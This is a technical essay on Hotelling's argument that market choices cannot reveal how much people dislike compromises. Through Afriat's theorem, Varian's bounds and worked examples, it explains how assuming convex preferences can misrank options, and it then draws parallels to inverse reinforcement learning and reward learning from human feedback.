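# Inferring human values from choices when preferences are not convex: Hotelling's argument and AI reward learning

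## Hotelling's argument about preferences that choices cannot show

Economists usually learn what people want by watching what they buy. If a shopper could have had either of two baskets for the same money and took the first, the shopper presumably liked it at least as well as the second. From many such choices at different prices, an economist can map the shopper's preferences. This method is called revealed preference. In January 1935 the American statistician and economist Harold Hotelling published a short argument that some of these maps must have blank areas. For certain kinds of preference, he wrote, an economist can tell from purchases at market prices that a blank area exists, but cannot tell how bad the baskets inside it are, no matter how many purchases are observed.

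Hotelling's argument concerns people who prefer extremes to compromises. For example, someone may like ten days by the sea and ten days in the mountains equally, but like five days of each much less, with a long train journey in between. This person will not buy the split holiday at any ordinary prices, so an observer cannot learn from their choices how much worse it would have been.

Developers train AI systems on records of human choices, hoping that the systems will come to act on what people value. This relies on the same inference from choice to value that Hotelling examined in shoppers' purchases. Such a system may one day have to act where choices do not reveal preferences, by offering someone a kind of compromise that nobody in the data ever chose.

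### Bundles, budgets and indifference curves

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. With two goods it is a pair (x, y), say x days by the sea and y days in the mountains, and one can plot it as a point on a graph. A mixture of two bundles adds a fraction of one to a fraction of the other, where the two fractions add up to 1. For example, half of (10, 0) plus half of (0, 10) is (5, 5). Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that every mixture of two bundles lies on the straight line that joins them on the graph.

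Suppose a day by the sea costs p, a day in the mountains costs q, and a shopper has w to spend. Osborne and Rubinstein define the budget set as every bundle (x, y) with px + qy ≤ w. This set is a triangle whose outer edge is a straight line, with a slope that depends only on the ratio of the two prices. Here, "straight budget" means a set of this kind, and "menu" means any set of options from which somebody chooses, whatever its shape.

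An indifference curve is a line through all the bundles that a person finds equally good, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. If more of either good is always welcome, curves further from the origin (the point where both quantities are zero) mark higher levels of satisfaction. A utility function gives all the bundles on a curve the same number, and gives better bundles higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters here. Two people with the utilities x + y and (x + y)² rank all bundles in the same way and will always choose alike.

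A shopper with a straight budget line wants to reach the highest indifference curve that the line touches. In the ordinary textbook case, the best bundle is where the line is tangent to that curve. The line and the curve have the same slope there, so we can infer from the purchase how much of one good the shopper would trade for a little of the other. If prices change and the shopper's money is adjusted each time to keep the line touching the same curve, the point of contact moves along the curve and traces it out. Market data can reveal a preference in this way as long as the curve is convex.

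Indifference curves have the right shape when preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, state the condition for bundles x and y. Whenever x is at least as good as y, tx + (1 − t)y is also at least as good as y, for every t between 0 and 1. The indifference curves then bow toward the origin or, in the limiting case, are straight. Where they bow, the more mountain days a person already has, the fewer sea days he or she will give up for another one. If preferences are not convex, some mixture is worse than both of the options mixed, and an indifference curve somewhere bulges away from the origin.

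Economists rely heavily on the assumption that preferences are convex. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) note in *Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets* that without convexity, demand becomes discontinuous and there may be no price at which supply meets demand. The assumption's convenience for theorists doesn't show that it is true of people.

### The passage of 1935

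Hotelling's argument takes up a few sentences on page 74 of "Demand Functions with Limited Budgets" (*Econometrica*, volume 3, issue 1). He supposes that indifference curves have a "wavy character", bending toward the origin in some places (he writes "convex to the origin") and away from it in others. He then asks which parts of such a curve a market could reveal.

If a budget line is tangent to an arched stretch of the curve, the curve drops below the line on either side of the point where they touch. The neighbouring bundles on the line therefore lie beyond the curve, so the shopper prefers them, and they cost the same. Since the tangency point is worse than the bundles near it on the line, the shopper moves away from it. The shopper can therefore choose only bundles on the sagging parts of the curve, and Hotelling calls the rest "essentially unobservable".

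As the price ratio gradually changes, the budget line turns. The purchase slides smoothly along one sagging stretch until the line touches two sagging stretches at once. The shopper is then indifferent between two quite different bundles. If the line turns slightly further, the purchase moves from one bundle to the other. Hotelling describes this as "an abrupt jumping of a point of tangency across a chasm". In what follows, a jump is a large change in the chosen bundle when prices change slightly. A person's hidden region is the set of options they would not choose from any straight budget.

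An observer can infer from the jump where the arch's two feet are and that the shopper finds them equally good, but not how high the arch rises between them. A low arch and a tall one with the same feet stop the board in the same place, so they lead to the same purchases at every price ratio. Hotelling writes that discontinuities in demand may therefore reveal that chasms exist, but "they can never measure their depth", and that the arched portions "must forever remain in unmeasurable obscurity".

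The depth of a gap is how much worse a compromise is than the extremes, measured by how much larger the compromise would have to be to be as good as they are. The measure uses quantities of goods because utility numbers only rank options, so the size of the difference between two of them has no meaning.

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences*, give an example of a preference for which all of this can be computed. Their consumer has utility x³y when x is at least as large as y, and xy³ when it is smaller, and so prefers to have a lot of one good and a little of the other, no matter which. This consumer spends three quarters of the money on whichever good is cheaper. With 80 to spend and both prices near 1, the consumer buys about (60, 20) when the first good is slightly cheaper and about (20, 60) when the second is, so the purchase jumps by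 40 units of each good as the price ratio passes 1. The consumer never buys the even bundle (40, 40), though it costs the same. The even bundle would have to be 14% larger, about (45.6, 45.6), to be as good as (60, 20), and that 14% is the depth of the gap.

The same example shows that an indifference curve must be convex to the origin at a bundle for the consumer to buy it, but that this does not guarantee a purchase, a point Hotelling's wording leaves out. This consumer's curve is convex everywhere except at a corner where the two quantities are equal. Yet the consumer never buys any bundle in which the ratio of the goods lies between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. The hidden region therefore includes convex stretches of the curve on either side of the corner.

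Halevy and colleagues think such preferences are common when people decide about risk, ambiguity or other people's shares. In another of their examples, a person divides money between two equally likely states of the world and has the utility √(larger amount) + ¼√(smaller amount). This person prefers an even chance of 1.806 or 0.390, which averages 1.098, to a certain 1.390. By the same formula, a certain payment would have to reach 1.44 to match the gamble. Halevy and colleagues call this person "elation seeking".

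Fifteen years after Hotelling, Samuelson (1950) agreed in *The problem of integrability in utility theory* that choices in a competitive market cannot reveal such points, which he called "shrouded in eternal darkness". His one exception was a buyer so large that his own purchases move the price. This buyer faces a curved budget and may settle at one of these points, where the slope of the budget gives the slope of the indifference curve.

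### Three people who buy the same holidays

A smaller example shows how much of people's preferences can stay hidden when we see only their purchases. Three people choose how many days to spend by the sea (x) and in the mountains (y). The first has utility x + y and cares only about the total number of days. The second has utility x² + y² and dislikes splitting a holiday. The third has utility max(x, y) and values only the longer of the two stays. Each can afford exactly 10 days of whichever kind is cheaper.

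Suppose that a day by the sea costs 100, a day in the mountains costs 125, and three people each have 1,000 to spend. Each can buy ten days by the sea, eight in the mountains, or a mix such as five by the sea and four in the mountains. The first person counts the total number of days, so these options score 10, 8 and 9. The second adds the squares of the days spent in each place, which gives 100, 64 and 41. The third counts only the longer stay, which gives 10, 8 and 5. All three choose ten days by the sea. At any other unequal prices, all three would also spend everything on the cheaper place, because that buys the most days in total and the longest single stay. It also gives the largest sum of squares, since for a given outlay that sum is greatest when all the money goes on one good, and the cheaper good gives the larger square. If the mountains became cheaper than the sea, all three would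 switch at the same point.

The second person's preferences also give a numerical example of Hotelling's first step. The indifference curve through (10, 0) is a quarter circle. At equal prices, a budget line is tangent to it at about (7.07, 7.07), where utility is 100, the lowest on the line. For the same money, this person could have about (14.14, 0), where utility is 200.

We can now ask each person what number z would make z days by the sea plus z days in the mountains exactly as good as ten days by the sea. The first person's answer satisfies 2z = 10, the second's satisfies 2z² = 100, and the third's is z = 10.

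| Utility | Buys when the sea is cheaper | Buys when the mountains are cheaper | Even split as good as (10, 0) | Depth: enlargement needed from (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) | none |
| x² + y² | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (7.07, 7.07) | 41% |
| max(x, y) | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 100% |

Anyone with a utility of the form xʳ + yʳ, where r is at least 1, buys in the same way as these three. As r grows, the value of z that makes (z, z) as good as (10, 0) rises from 5 towards 10 without reaching it. The purchases do show that z is at least 5. If (4, 4) were as good as (10, 0), then at nearly equal prices the person could have bought (4, 4) with money left over, and so done better than with the ten days by the sea they actually bought. The assumption that more is better implies that z is at most 10, because (10, 10) contains everything in (10, 0) and more.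 The purchases give no information about where z lies between these limits.

The range matters when somebody acts on it. Suppose a travel agent, whose purchase records don't distinguish the three customers, offers each of them six days by the sea and six in the mountains instead of ten days by the sea, at no extra cost. The first customer gains two days. The second loses by the exchange, since 72 is less than 100, and the third is left with the equivalent of a six-day holiday instead of a ten-day one.

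### What a jump can prove

The first customer is also a problem for Hotelling's argument, because this person jumps from the sea to the mountains just as the others do but has no gap. The indifference curves are straight lines, so a mixture is exactly as good as the bundles mixed, and the preference counts as convex. A jump alone therefore does not prove that a preference is non-convex in the strict sense that some compromise is worse than both extremes, and the "may" is needed in Hotelling's statement that discontinuities "may reveal the existence of chasms". In principle, one price ratio could tell the people apart. When both kinds of day cost exactly the same, the first person may buy (5, 5) and the other two never will. But the first person may equally well buy (10, 0), and real prices are seldom exactly equal.

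Also, nobody ever observes a jump. An observer has only a finite list of purchases at particular prices, so a very steep response can look like a jump. Halevy and colleagues have their consumer, the one with x³y and xy³, shop twice with 80 to spend, at prices (1, 1.13) and then at (1.13, 1). The purchases are about (60, 17.7) and (17.7, 60), which are far apart for such a modest change in prices. They then show that the utility x⁰·⁹ + y⁰·⁹ fits both purchases. Its indifference curves bow toward the origin everywhere, so a person with this utility would move through the middle quickly but continuously as prices changed.

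The two utilities disagree about how much of each good an even bundle must hold to be as good as the purchases, which is what the observer wants to know. Under the consumer's real preference the amount is about 44.2, while under the gap-free substitute it is 38.2, slightly less than the halfway point between the two purchases. A third purchase, at prices only 5% apart, would distinguish the two utilities, since the real consumer would still buy the goods at a little over 3 to 1 and a consumer with the substitute utility would buy them at about 1.6 to 1. But some other convex preference could then fit all three purchases, by a theorem about finite purchase records that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Hotelling's claim is therefore too optimistic when the record is finite. Purchases recorded at every price ratio can show where a jump is, though not how deep it is, but a finite record does not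 even establish that there is a jump.

### From purchases to reward learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour, on the assumption that the person is pursuing that reward. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour, such as a record of how a person drives, and looks for reward functions that would make it sensible. The roads and traffic constrain the driver as the budget constrained Hotelling's shopper.

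Developers train chatbots with reward learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Because people choose between only two answers and there are no prices, a developer can ask them to compare a compromise directly with an extreme. This leaves open whether developers make such comparisons and what the results can establish.

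Both kinds of method need some account of human inconsistency, because people presented twice with the same menu do not always choose the same thing. The usual account is the logit choice rule, the assumption that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For two options A and B with values V(A) and V(B), the probability of choosing A is

e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

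Under the logistic choice rule, a person picks each of two equally valued options half the time. If A is better by 1, the person picks it about 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, about 95%. Hotelling's shopper makes no mistakes. If people instead err as this rule describes, how often they pick the compromise over the extreme shows how much worse they find it, so their choices seem to reveal that depth after all. But this estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about how people err.

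Researchers in reward learning do not seem to have discussed Hotelling's passage by name. The economists cited above write about consumers and investors, so the connection between the two subjects rests on their shared mathematics. It raises the practical question, for anyone who builds or evaluates a reward learning system, of how much of what people value can be inferred from their choices when some of them may dislike compromises, and how the system should handle what their choices do not reveal.

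## Work out what choices at market prices leave open

Hotelling argued from a drawing of a single wavy curve. Economists have since proved that whenever some preference fits a finite record of purchases from straight budgets, a convex preference fits it too. Such a record therefore cannot even establish that a chasm exists. An analyst who reports convex preferences based on such a record is assuming the convexity, and may rank two options in the wrong order as a result.

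### Which records fit a preference at all

For each recorded purchase t, an economist knows the bundle bₜ the person bought and the prices pₜ at the time. Any bundle b would have cost pₜ·b at those prices. If b cost no more than bₜ, the person could have bought b but chose bₜ, so economists call bₜ "revealed preferred" to b. If b cost less than bₜ, they call bₜ "strictly revealed preferred" to b, because the person could have used the leftover money to get something a little better than b.

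The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes a violation as a chain of purchases in which each is revealed preferred to the next, and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

Two choices are enough for a violation. Suppose a traveller has 1,000 to spend, and a day in the mountains costs 200 while a day by the sea costs 100. The traveller buys two days by the sea and four in the mountains, although four by the sea and two in the mountains would have cost only 800. The next year the prices are swapped, and the traveller buys four days by the sea and two in the mountains, although the first year's holiday would now have cost only 800. Each holiday is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so a utility function would have to give each a higher number than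 the other.

The one way to fit even this record is to suppose that the traveller is indifferent between all holidays. Economists rule this out because it would explain any behaviour. They usually require preferences to be locally non-satiated, which means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it.

People who maximise a utility of this kind never violate GARP. Utility can never rise going down the chain, but in a violation the last link would make the last bundle better than the first, which is impossible. Surprisingly, GARP is the only restriction. If a record has no cycles, some utility function without chasms explains every purchase in it.

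### Afriat's theorem

Afriat proved this in 1967 for finite records of purchases from straight budgets. As Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem, four conditions are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference fits the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(bₛ − bₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
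4. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits the record.

A function is concave if its value at any mixture of two bundles is at least as large as the same mixture of its values at the two bundles. A person with a concave utility function has convex preferences. Exactly the same records satisfy the first condition, which allows preferences with any number of chasms, and the fourth, which allows none. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, calls this the best-known implication of the theorem.

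The concave function comes from the third condition, known as the Afriat inequalities. We can read uₜ as the utility of purchase t, and λₜ as the utility of one more unit of money at the time. Under the inequalities, the utility of bₛ can exceed that of bₜ by at most the extra money bₛ would have cost at prices pₜ, multiplied by λₜ.

Given numbers that satisfy the inequalities, the analyst writes down one simple function for each purchase:

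uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(b − bₜ).

Each day t gives a tilted plane above the graph of bundles. Its height is uₜ at the bundle bought that day, and rises or falls in proportion to the cost of b at that day's prices. The utility of any bundle b is the height of the lowest plane above it. Taking the lowest plane at every point gives a concave surface, like a roof with flat faces that can have ridges but no valleys.

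We still need to check that the function explains the purchases. The inequalities ensure that no other plane lies below purchase t's plane at bₜ, so the utility of bₜ is uₜ. Any other bundle the person could have afforded that day costs no more than bₜ, so purchase t's plane is no higher than uₜ there. Utility is the height of the lowest plane, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than bₜ.

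The construction is very simple for the consumer of Halevy and colleagues, who has utility x³y when x is at least y and xy³ otherwise, and who dislikes even bundles. Give this consumer 90 to spend, first at prices (1, 1.13) and then at (1.13, 1). The consumer buys about A = (67.5, 19.9) the first time and B = (19.9, 67.5) the second. Set u at 90 and λ at 1 for both purchases. The two planes are then the costs of a bundle at the two sets of prices, and the utility is whichever cost is lower:

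min(x + 1.13y, 1.13x + y).

This function gives A and B 90 each, and nothing the consumer could afford on either occasion gets more than 90. So it fits the record perfectly, but like the gap-free utility x⁰·⁹ + y⁰·⁹ in the previous section, it does not reflect the consumer's dislike of even bundles.

### Why the convex fit is always available

Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, trace this to the fact that the record of choices is finite and utility numbers only rank bundles. In their example, a consumer buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), then (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), then (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). The consumer likes the first bundle best and the last one least.

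Suppose an analyst gives the three bundles utilities of 3, 1 and 0. This ranks them correctly, but no concave function with these values can explain the purchases. The bundle (3, 1) lies halfway between the best and the worst, so a concave function must give it a utility of at least 1.5. But on the second occasion the consumer spent 8 on (2, 2), which has a utility of only 1, when (3, 1) also cost 8.

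But the analyst can replace 3, 1 and 0 with any numbers in the same order, since only the order matters. Polisson and Renou use ¾, ½ and 0. The step from the middle bundle to the best is now smaller than the step from the worst to the middle. The halfway point needs only ⅜, which is less than the middle bundle's ½, so the difficulty is gone. In general, each purchase in the middle of the ranking limits how large the steps above it can be relative to the steps below. With finitely many purchases, there is a strictest limit, and the analyst can satisfy them all by making each step up the ranking smaller than the last by a fixed factor.

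In a 1973 passage that Polisson and Renou quote, Diewert concluded that a finite record of choices will never reveal a non-convex preference, because the utility function built from it is continuous, increasing and concave however irregular the person's true preferences are.

The argument depends on being free to choose how far apart the utilities are, so an analyst can avoid its conclusion by assuming a theory that restricts that choice. Under expected utility theory, for example, a person values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so the differences between utilities affect which gambles the person accepts. Polisson and Renou point out that an analyst can then no longer assume concavity without loss of generality, so purchases can be evidence against it. But this extra information comes from the theory. If the person does not maximise expected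 utility, a test that assumes they do may attribute the theory's failure to the curvature of utility.

### More purchases of the same kind

Afriat's theorem covers only finite records, but unlimited records leave open most of what finite ones do. *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* (Reny, 2015) shows that three conditions are equivalent for any record of purchases from straight budgets, finite or infinite: the record satisfies GARP, some utility function fits it, and some strictly increasing and quasiconcave utility function fits it. A utility function is quasiconcave when the preference it represents is convex.

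Reny needed a new construction because the trick of shrinking the steps works only when there are finitely many of them. For a finite record, the new construction calculates the utility of a bundle b from chains of purchases. A chain starts at b, and each later bundle in it was bought when the one before it was affordable. The chain's total is the sum of how much cheaper the earlier bundle was each time. The utility of b is minus the largest total of any such chain. Bundles that were never affordable get utilities of zero or more from any suitable increasing function. If the person bought one bundle when a second was affordable, every chain for the first extends to a chain for the second, so the second cannot have the higher utility. GARP guarantees that a chain cannot increase its total by returning to a bundle already in it. This function does not use λ, and Reny extended it to infinite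 records by a limiting argument.

An infinite record can rule out concave utility, a stronger property than convex preferences require. In the 2014 working paper, Reny gives the example of a consumer whose utility is b + √(a + b²), where a and b are the quantities of two goods. The indifference curves are straight lines that are not parallel. No renumbering of the curves makes the function concave, so no concave function fits a record of purchases at all prices and budgets. The consumer still has convex preferences, and no chasm, because the lines are straight.

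An infinite record is also no better at exposing inconsistency. By Reny's theorem, if a person's complete pattern of demand cannot come from maximising utility, some finite set of their choices already violates GARP. So for any record of this kind, however long, either no utility function fits it or a quasiconcave one does. The holiday-maker with utility x² + y², who hates splitting a holiday, could buy holidays at every price ratio and every budget, and x + y would still fit every choice.

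Quah and Tang have extended the result to some budgets with curved edges. It still holds if the bundles outside the budget form a convex set, as they do when the edge bows toward the origin. Quantity discounts can produce such edges because they favour buying a lot of one good over buying a mix. Purchases made under these discounts, like purchases at fixed prices, cannot refute convexity.

This is compatible with Hotelling's view that discontinuities may reveal chasms, because Afriat and Reny require only that each purchase be among the best bundles the person could afford, and others might have been just as good. Suppose an observer somehow knew every bundle that a person would be willing to buy from a given budget, and hence every bundle the person would refuse. When days by the sea and in the mountains cost the same, the holiday-maker who hates splitting would accept ten days of either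 and refuse everything in between. No convex preference produces this pattern. If both extremes are best, a mixture of them costs the same and, under a convex preference, is at least as good as either, so it must be best as well.

Quah and Tang consider a record of every bundle a person would accept from each budget. They prove that, with straight budgets, a strictly increasing and convex preference reproduces this record exactly if and only if every mixture of bundles acceptable from a budget is also acceptable from it, and the record satisfies a no-cycle condition somewhat like GARP. Someone can therefore detect Hotelling's chasm if they know what a person would refuse at the exact price ratio where the jump occurs. Ordinary purchase records show one purchase at a time and do not list the alternatives the person would have been equally happy with. Even the ideal record would not show how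 deep the chasm is, because the holiday-makers whose chasms are 41% and 100% deep accept the same two holidays at equal prices and refuse the same ones.

### Bounds that assume convexity without stating it

This can do harm mainly when analysts treat a convex fit as the only possibility, as a widely used method does. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) set out to test purchase records, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. He proposed a way to bound a person's indifference curve, even through a bundle the person never bought.

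Call the bundle D. The analyst first finds the prices at which the person could have bought D without violating GARP. Varian counts a bundle as worse than D if buying D at every one of those prices would strictly reveal that bundle to be worse, either directly or through a chain of other purchases. He counts a bundle as better than D if, at every price at which the person could consistently have bought it, it would be strictly revealed preferred to D. Varian stated that, for any utility function that fits the record, the indifference curve through D must pass between these two groups.

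Halevy and colleagues found that Varian's statement holds only for convex preferences, a restriction that it omits and that, according to them, the later literature never discussed, although the method had become textbook material. The list of prices for D is never empty, because by Afriat's theorem a concave utility fits the record, and a person with that utility would buy D at some price. But if D lies in the hidden region, the actual person would not buy it at any price, and the method's conclusions about their preferences depend on assuming that they would.

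The consumer who bought A and B never bought C = (44, 44) or D = (26, 55). D costs 88.15 at the first prices and 84.38 at the second. Both are less than 90, so A and B are each strictly revealed preferred to D. The mixture halfway between A and B is about (43.7, 43.7). If the consumer's preferences are convex, this mixture is at least as good as the worse of A and B, so it is better than D. C contains slightly more of both goods than the mixture, so every increasing, convex preference that fits the two purchases ranks C above D.

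The consumer ranks them the other way round. D has a utility of 26 × 55³ = 4,325,750, and C has 44⁴ = 3,748,096. C would have to be about 3.6% larger to be as good as D.

| Bundle | Cost at (1, 1.13) | Cost at (1.13, 1) | Utility in the concave fit | Consumer's actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (67.5, 19.9) | 90.00 | 96.19 | 90.00 | 6.12 million |
| B = (19.9, 67.5) | 96.19 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 6.12 million |
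| C = (44, 44) | 93.72 | 93.72 | 93.72 | 3.75 million |
| D = (26, 55) | 88.15 | 84.38 | 84.38 | 4.33 million |

The concave fit is the lower-of-two-costs function described above. It ranks C first among the four bundles, although the consumer ranks it last. The inference from the purchases that C ranks above D fails only at the step about the mixture, which assumes convexity, and nothing in the purchases shows that this step is wrong.

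(The 2016 manuscript of the paper, which Halevy and colleagues published in a journal in 2017, prints the consumer's budget as 80. With 80 the consumer could not have afforded D on either occasion, so the purchases would not place D below A and B, and the ranking of C above D would not follow. It does follow with a budget of 90, which is why the calculations use that figure.)

The second example has the same structure but involves money at risk, and it is easier to imagine somebody making these choices. An investor divides a wealth of 1 between two assets, one for each of two equally likely states, and each asset pays out only in its own state. At prices of 0.450 and 0.425, the investor buys a portfolio that pays 0.124 in the first state and 2.222 in the second. At prices of 0.250 and 0.400, the investor buys one that pays 3.850 in the first state and 0.094 in the second. This investor is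 the "elation seeking" person from the previous section, who cares mostly about the larger of the two amounts.

An adviser who knows only these two purchases wants to know whether the investor would prefer a gamble that pays 0.390 or 1.806 to a certain payment of 1.390. The investor could have afforded the gamble both times but bought something else, so the investor prefers both purchases to the gamble. A mixture of three quarters of the gamble and one quarter of the second purchase pays about 1.255 or 1.378. If preferences are convex, this mixture is at least as good as the gamble. The certain payment is higher in both states, so an adviser who assumes convexity concludes that the investor would prefer it to the gamble. But this investor prefers the gamble, as the previous section showed, so replacing it with the certain payment would make the investor worse off.

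### Bounds from monotonicity alone

Halevy and colleagues propose keeping the part of Varian's method that does not depend on convexity. They assume only that preferences are monotonic, meaning that a bundle with more of every good is better. One bundle then counts as better than another if it contains more of every good, if the person bought it when the other was cheaper, or if a chain of such comparisons connects the two. For example, the first bundle may contain more of every good than a recorded purchase, which the person made when the second bundle was cheaper. Halevy and colleagues prove that every monotonic utility function that fits the record respects these rankings, whether or not it has chasms. They also cite 2012 work by Jan Heufer, which implies that no tighter limit is possible on the side of the better bundles without a further assumption.

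The two purchases do not rank C and D. Neither bundle contains more of both goods than the other, or than A or B, so no chain leads from one to the other. This is the correct conclusion because x³y and its counterpart rank D higher, the concave fit ranks C higher, and both explain everything the consumer did.

Without assuming convexity, we get correct but much wider limits on the even bundle (z, z) that is exactly as good as D. Monotonicity alone puts z between 26 and 55, because (55, 55) contains all of D and more, and D contains all of (26, 26) and more. Assuming convexity narrows the range to between 35.5 and 41.7. The upper limit comes from the straight line from A to D, which crosses the even bundles at (41.7, 41.7). That bundle is a mixture of A and D, so under convexity it is at least as good as D. The lower limit comes from the line from B through D, which reaches the even bundles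 at (35.5, 35.5). D is a mixture of B and that bundle, and B is better than D. If the even bundle were also better than D, convexity would make D better than itself, which is impossible. The true value of z is 45.6, which is outside the convex limits but within those from monotonicity.

One can do the same calculation for an observer who has seen this consumer shop at every price ratio and with every budget.

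| What the observer has seen | Limits on z if preferences are convex | Limits on z from monotonicity alone | True z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two purchases, A and B | 35.5 to 41.7 | 26 to 55 | 45.6 |
| Purchases at all prices and budgets | exactly 40.5 | 36.7 to 55 | 45.6 |

The unlimited record raises the lower monotonic limit to 36.7. At equal prices and a budget of about 73.3, the consumer is willing to buy (18.3, 55) when (36.7, 36.7) costs the same, and D contains everything in (18.3, 55) and more. The upper limit does not change. For the analyst who assumes convexity, the two limits meet at 40.5. With 81 to spend at equal prices, the consumer would buy about (20.3, 60.8) or the reverse, and both D and (40.5, 40.5) lie on the line between these purchases. Convexity would make every bundle between the two purchases equally good, so the analyst uses the additional data to put z at exactly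 40.5, which is still wrong by about 11%.

Each of the three holiday-makers in the previous section would find some even split of days as good as ten days by the sea. An analyst who assumes monotonicity can infer from their purchases that this split has between 5 and 10 days of each kind. An analyst who also assumed convexity would answer 5 for all three, which is right only for the one who values a holiday by its total number of days.

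Without convexity, the bounds on the value of the investor's gamble are so wide that they are nearly useless to an adviser. Halevy and colleagues note that the two portfolios cannot be used to compare the gamble with a certain payment unless one pays more in both states. The certain payment that is as good as the gamble could therefore be anything from 0.390 to 1.806. Assuming convexity would narrow the range to about 0.94 to 1.34, but this excludes the investor's true figure of 1.44.

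Such gaps also arise outside these examples. Suppose a purchase is revealed preferred to a bundle that nobody bought, but does not contain more of every good. Halevy and colleagues observe that there are then always other bundles that convexity would rank above the unbought one but that monotonicity leaves unranked. This will usually be the case, since most purchases contain more of some goods and less of others than the alternatives.

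Whether to use the wider bounds depends on which error would be worse for the analyst. If the person's preferences are convex, the wider bounds discard true conclusions, and someone forecasting grocery sales may do better with Varian's. If the preferences have chasms, Varian's bounds can be wrong in exactly the cases where someone is considering offering the person a compromise. The analyst cannot tell from purchases on straight budgets whether the preferences are convex. Halevy and colleagues therefore recommend looking for non-convexities with other menus, such as direct choices between two bundles, before anyone uses Varian's bounds to judge what would make a person better off.

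## Work out what observed behaviour leaves open in inverse reinforcement learning

A shopper chooses once from a menu with a straight edge. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses records of long series of choices, such as those made while driving across a town or walking along a path, where each choice changes the options that follow. If we describe this behaviour in a suitable way, the menus also have flat edges, so part of Hotelling's problem returns. But an experimenter can rearrange a person's surroundings more freely than an economist can rearrange prices, and can sometimes measure a gap that no purchase would reveal.

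### Behaviour as a point in a polytope

Researchers describe a person's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the person can be in), actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state. Under a deterministic policy, the person always takes the same action in the same state.

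The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, define this frequency for state s and action a as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose a traveller chooses each day between the sea and the mountains, and γ is 0.9. The first day has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. A traveller who spends the first day by the sea and every later day in the mountains has an occupancy of 0.1 for the sea and 0.9 for the mountains.

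Not every list of frequencies is possible, because a person can be in a state only as often as they start or arrive there. This gives one linear equation for each state. Frequencies also can't be negative, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as the set of all mixtures of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures, so every corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Working with points of the polytope instead of policies loses little information because, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, each point corresponds to exactly one stationary policy on the states that the person can reach.

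A policy's expected reward is simple to calculate from its occupancy measure. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, give it as

Σ r(s, a) d(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Rewards multiply frequencies here in the way that prices multiply quantities in a shopper's bill, so expected reward is linear on the polytope. In Hotelling's drawing the edge of the menu was straight and the indifference curve was wavy. Here the menu has corners, and all equally good policies lie on a flat plane.

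### What one optimal policy shows

A person who maximises expected reward chooses a point where the polytope touches the highest of these planes that it reaches. This point corresponds to Hotelling's tangency point. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes revealed preference theory as similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning, but it does not make the comparison with Hotelling's tangency, which is deduced here from the geometry.

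A shopper's tangency point reveals the slope of the indifference curve there, but a plane that touches a polytope at a corner can tilt in many directions without touching it anywhere else. Some corner is optimal whatever the reward, so observing an optimal policy shows only which rewards make it optimal. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described these rewards as the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action the person could have taken there. Each inequality requires the chosen action to be worth at least as much, in the long run, as the alternative. The Afriat inequalities play the same role for purchases.

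*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes the same set geometrically and extends the description to people whose behaviour is constrained. Its most important result for compromises is that if a person never takes some action, the observer can lower that action's reward by any amount and the observed policy stays optimal. The observer therefore can't tell from the policy how low the reward is, which is the same limit as Hotelling's unmeasurable depth.

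For example, a walker is on a path from A to B, with M somewhere between them. Stopping at A or B gives a reward of 10, stopping at an ordinary spot gives 0, and each step subtracts 1. An observer knows this and wants to infer the reward for stopping at M. The walker starts near M, on the side away from A, passes M, and stops at A two steps later. The walker could have stopped at M but preferred to go on for 10 − 2 = 8. The reward at M is therefore at most 8, but the observed walk sets no lower limit, so it could equally be 7, 0 or −1,000.

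The observer has still learned that there is a dip at M, which lies between two places worth 10 and is at least 2 worse than either. No list of purchases at fixed prices could establish this. The record sets no upper limit on the dip's depth.

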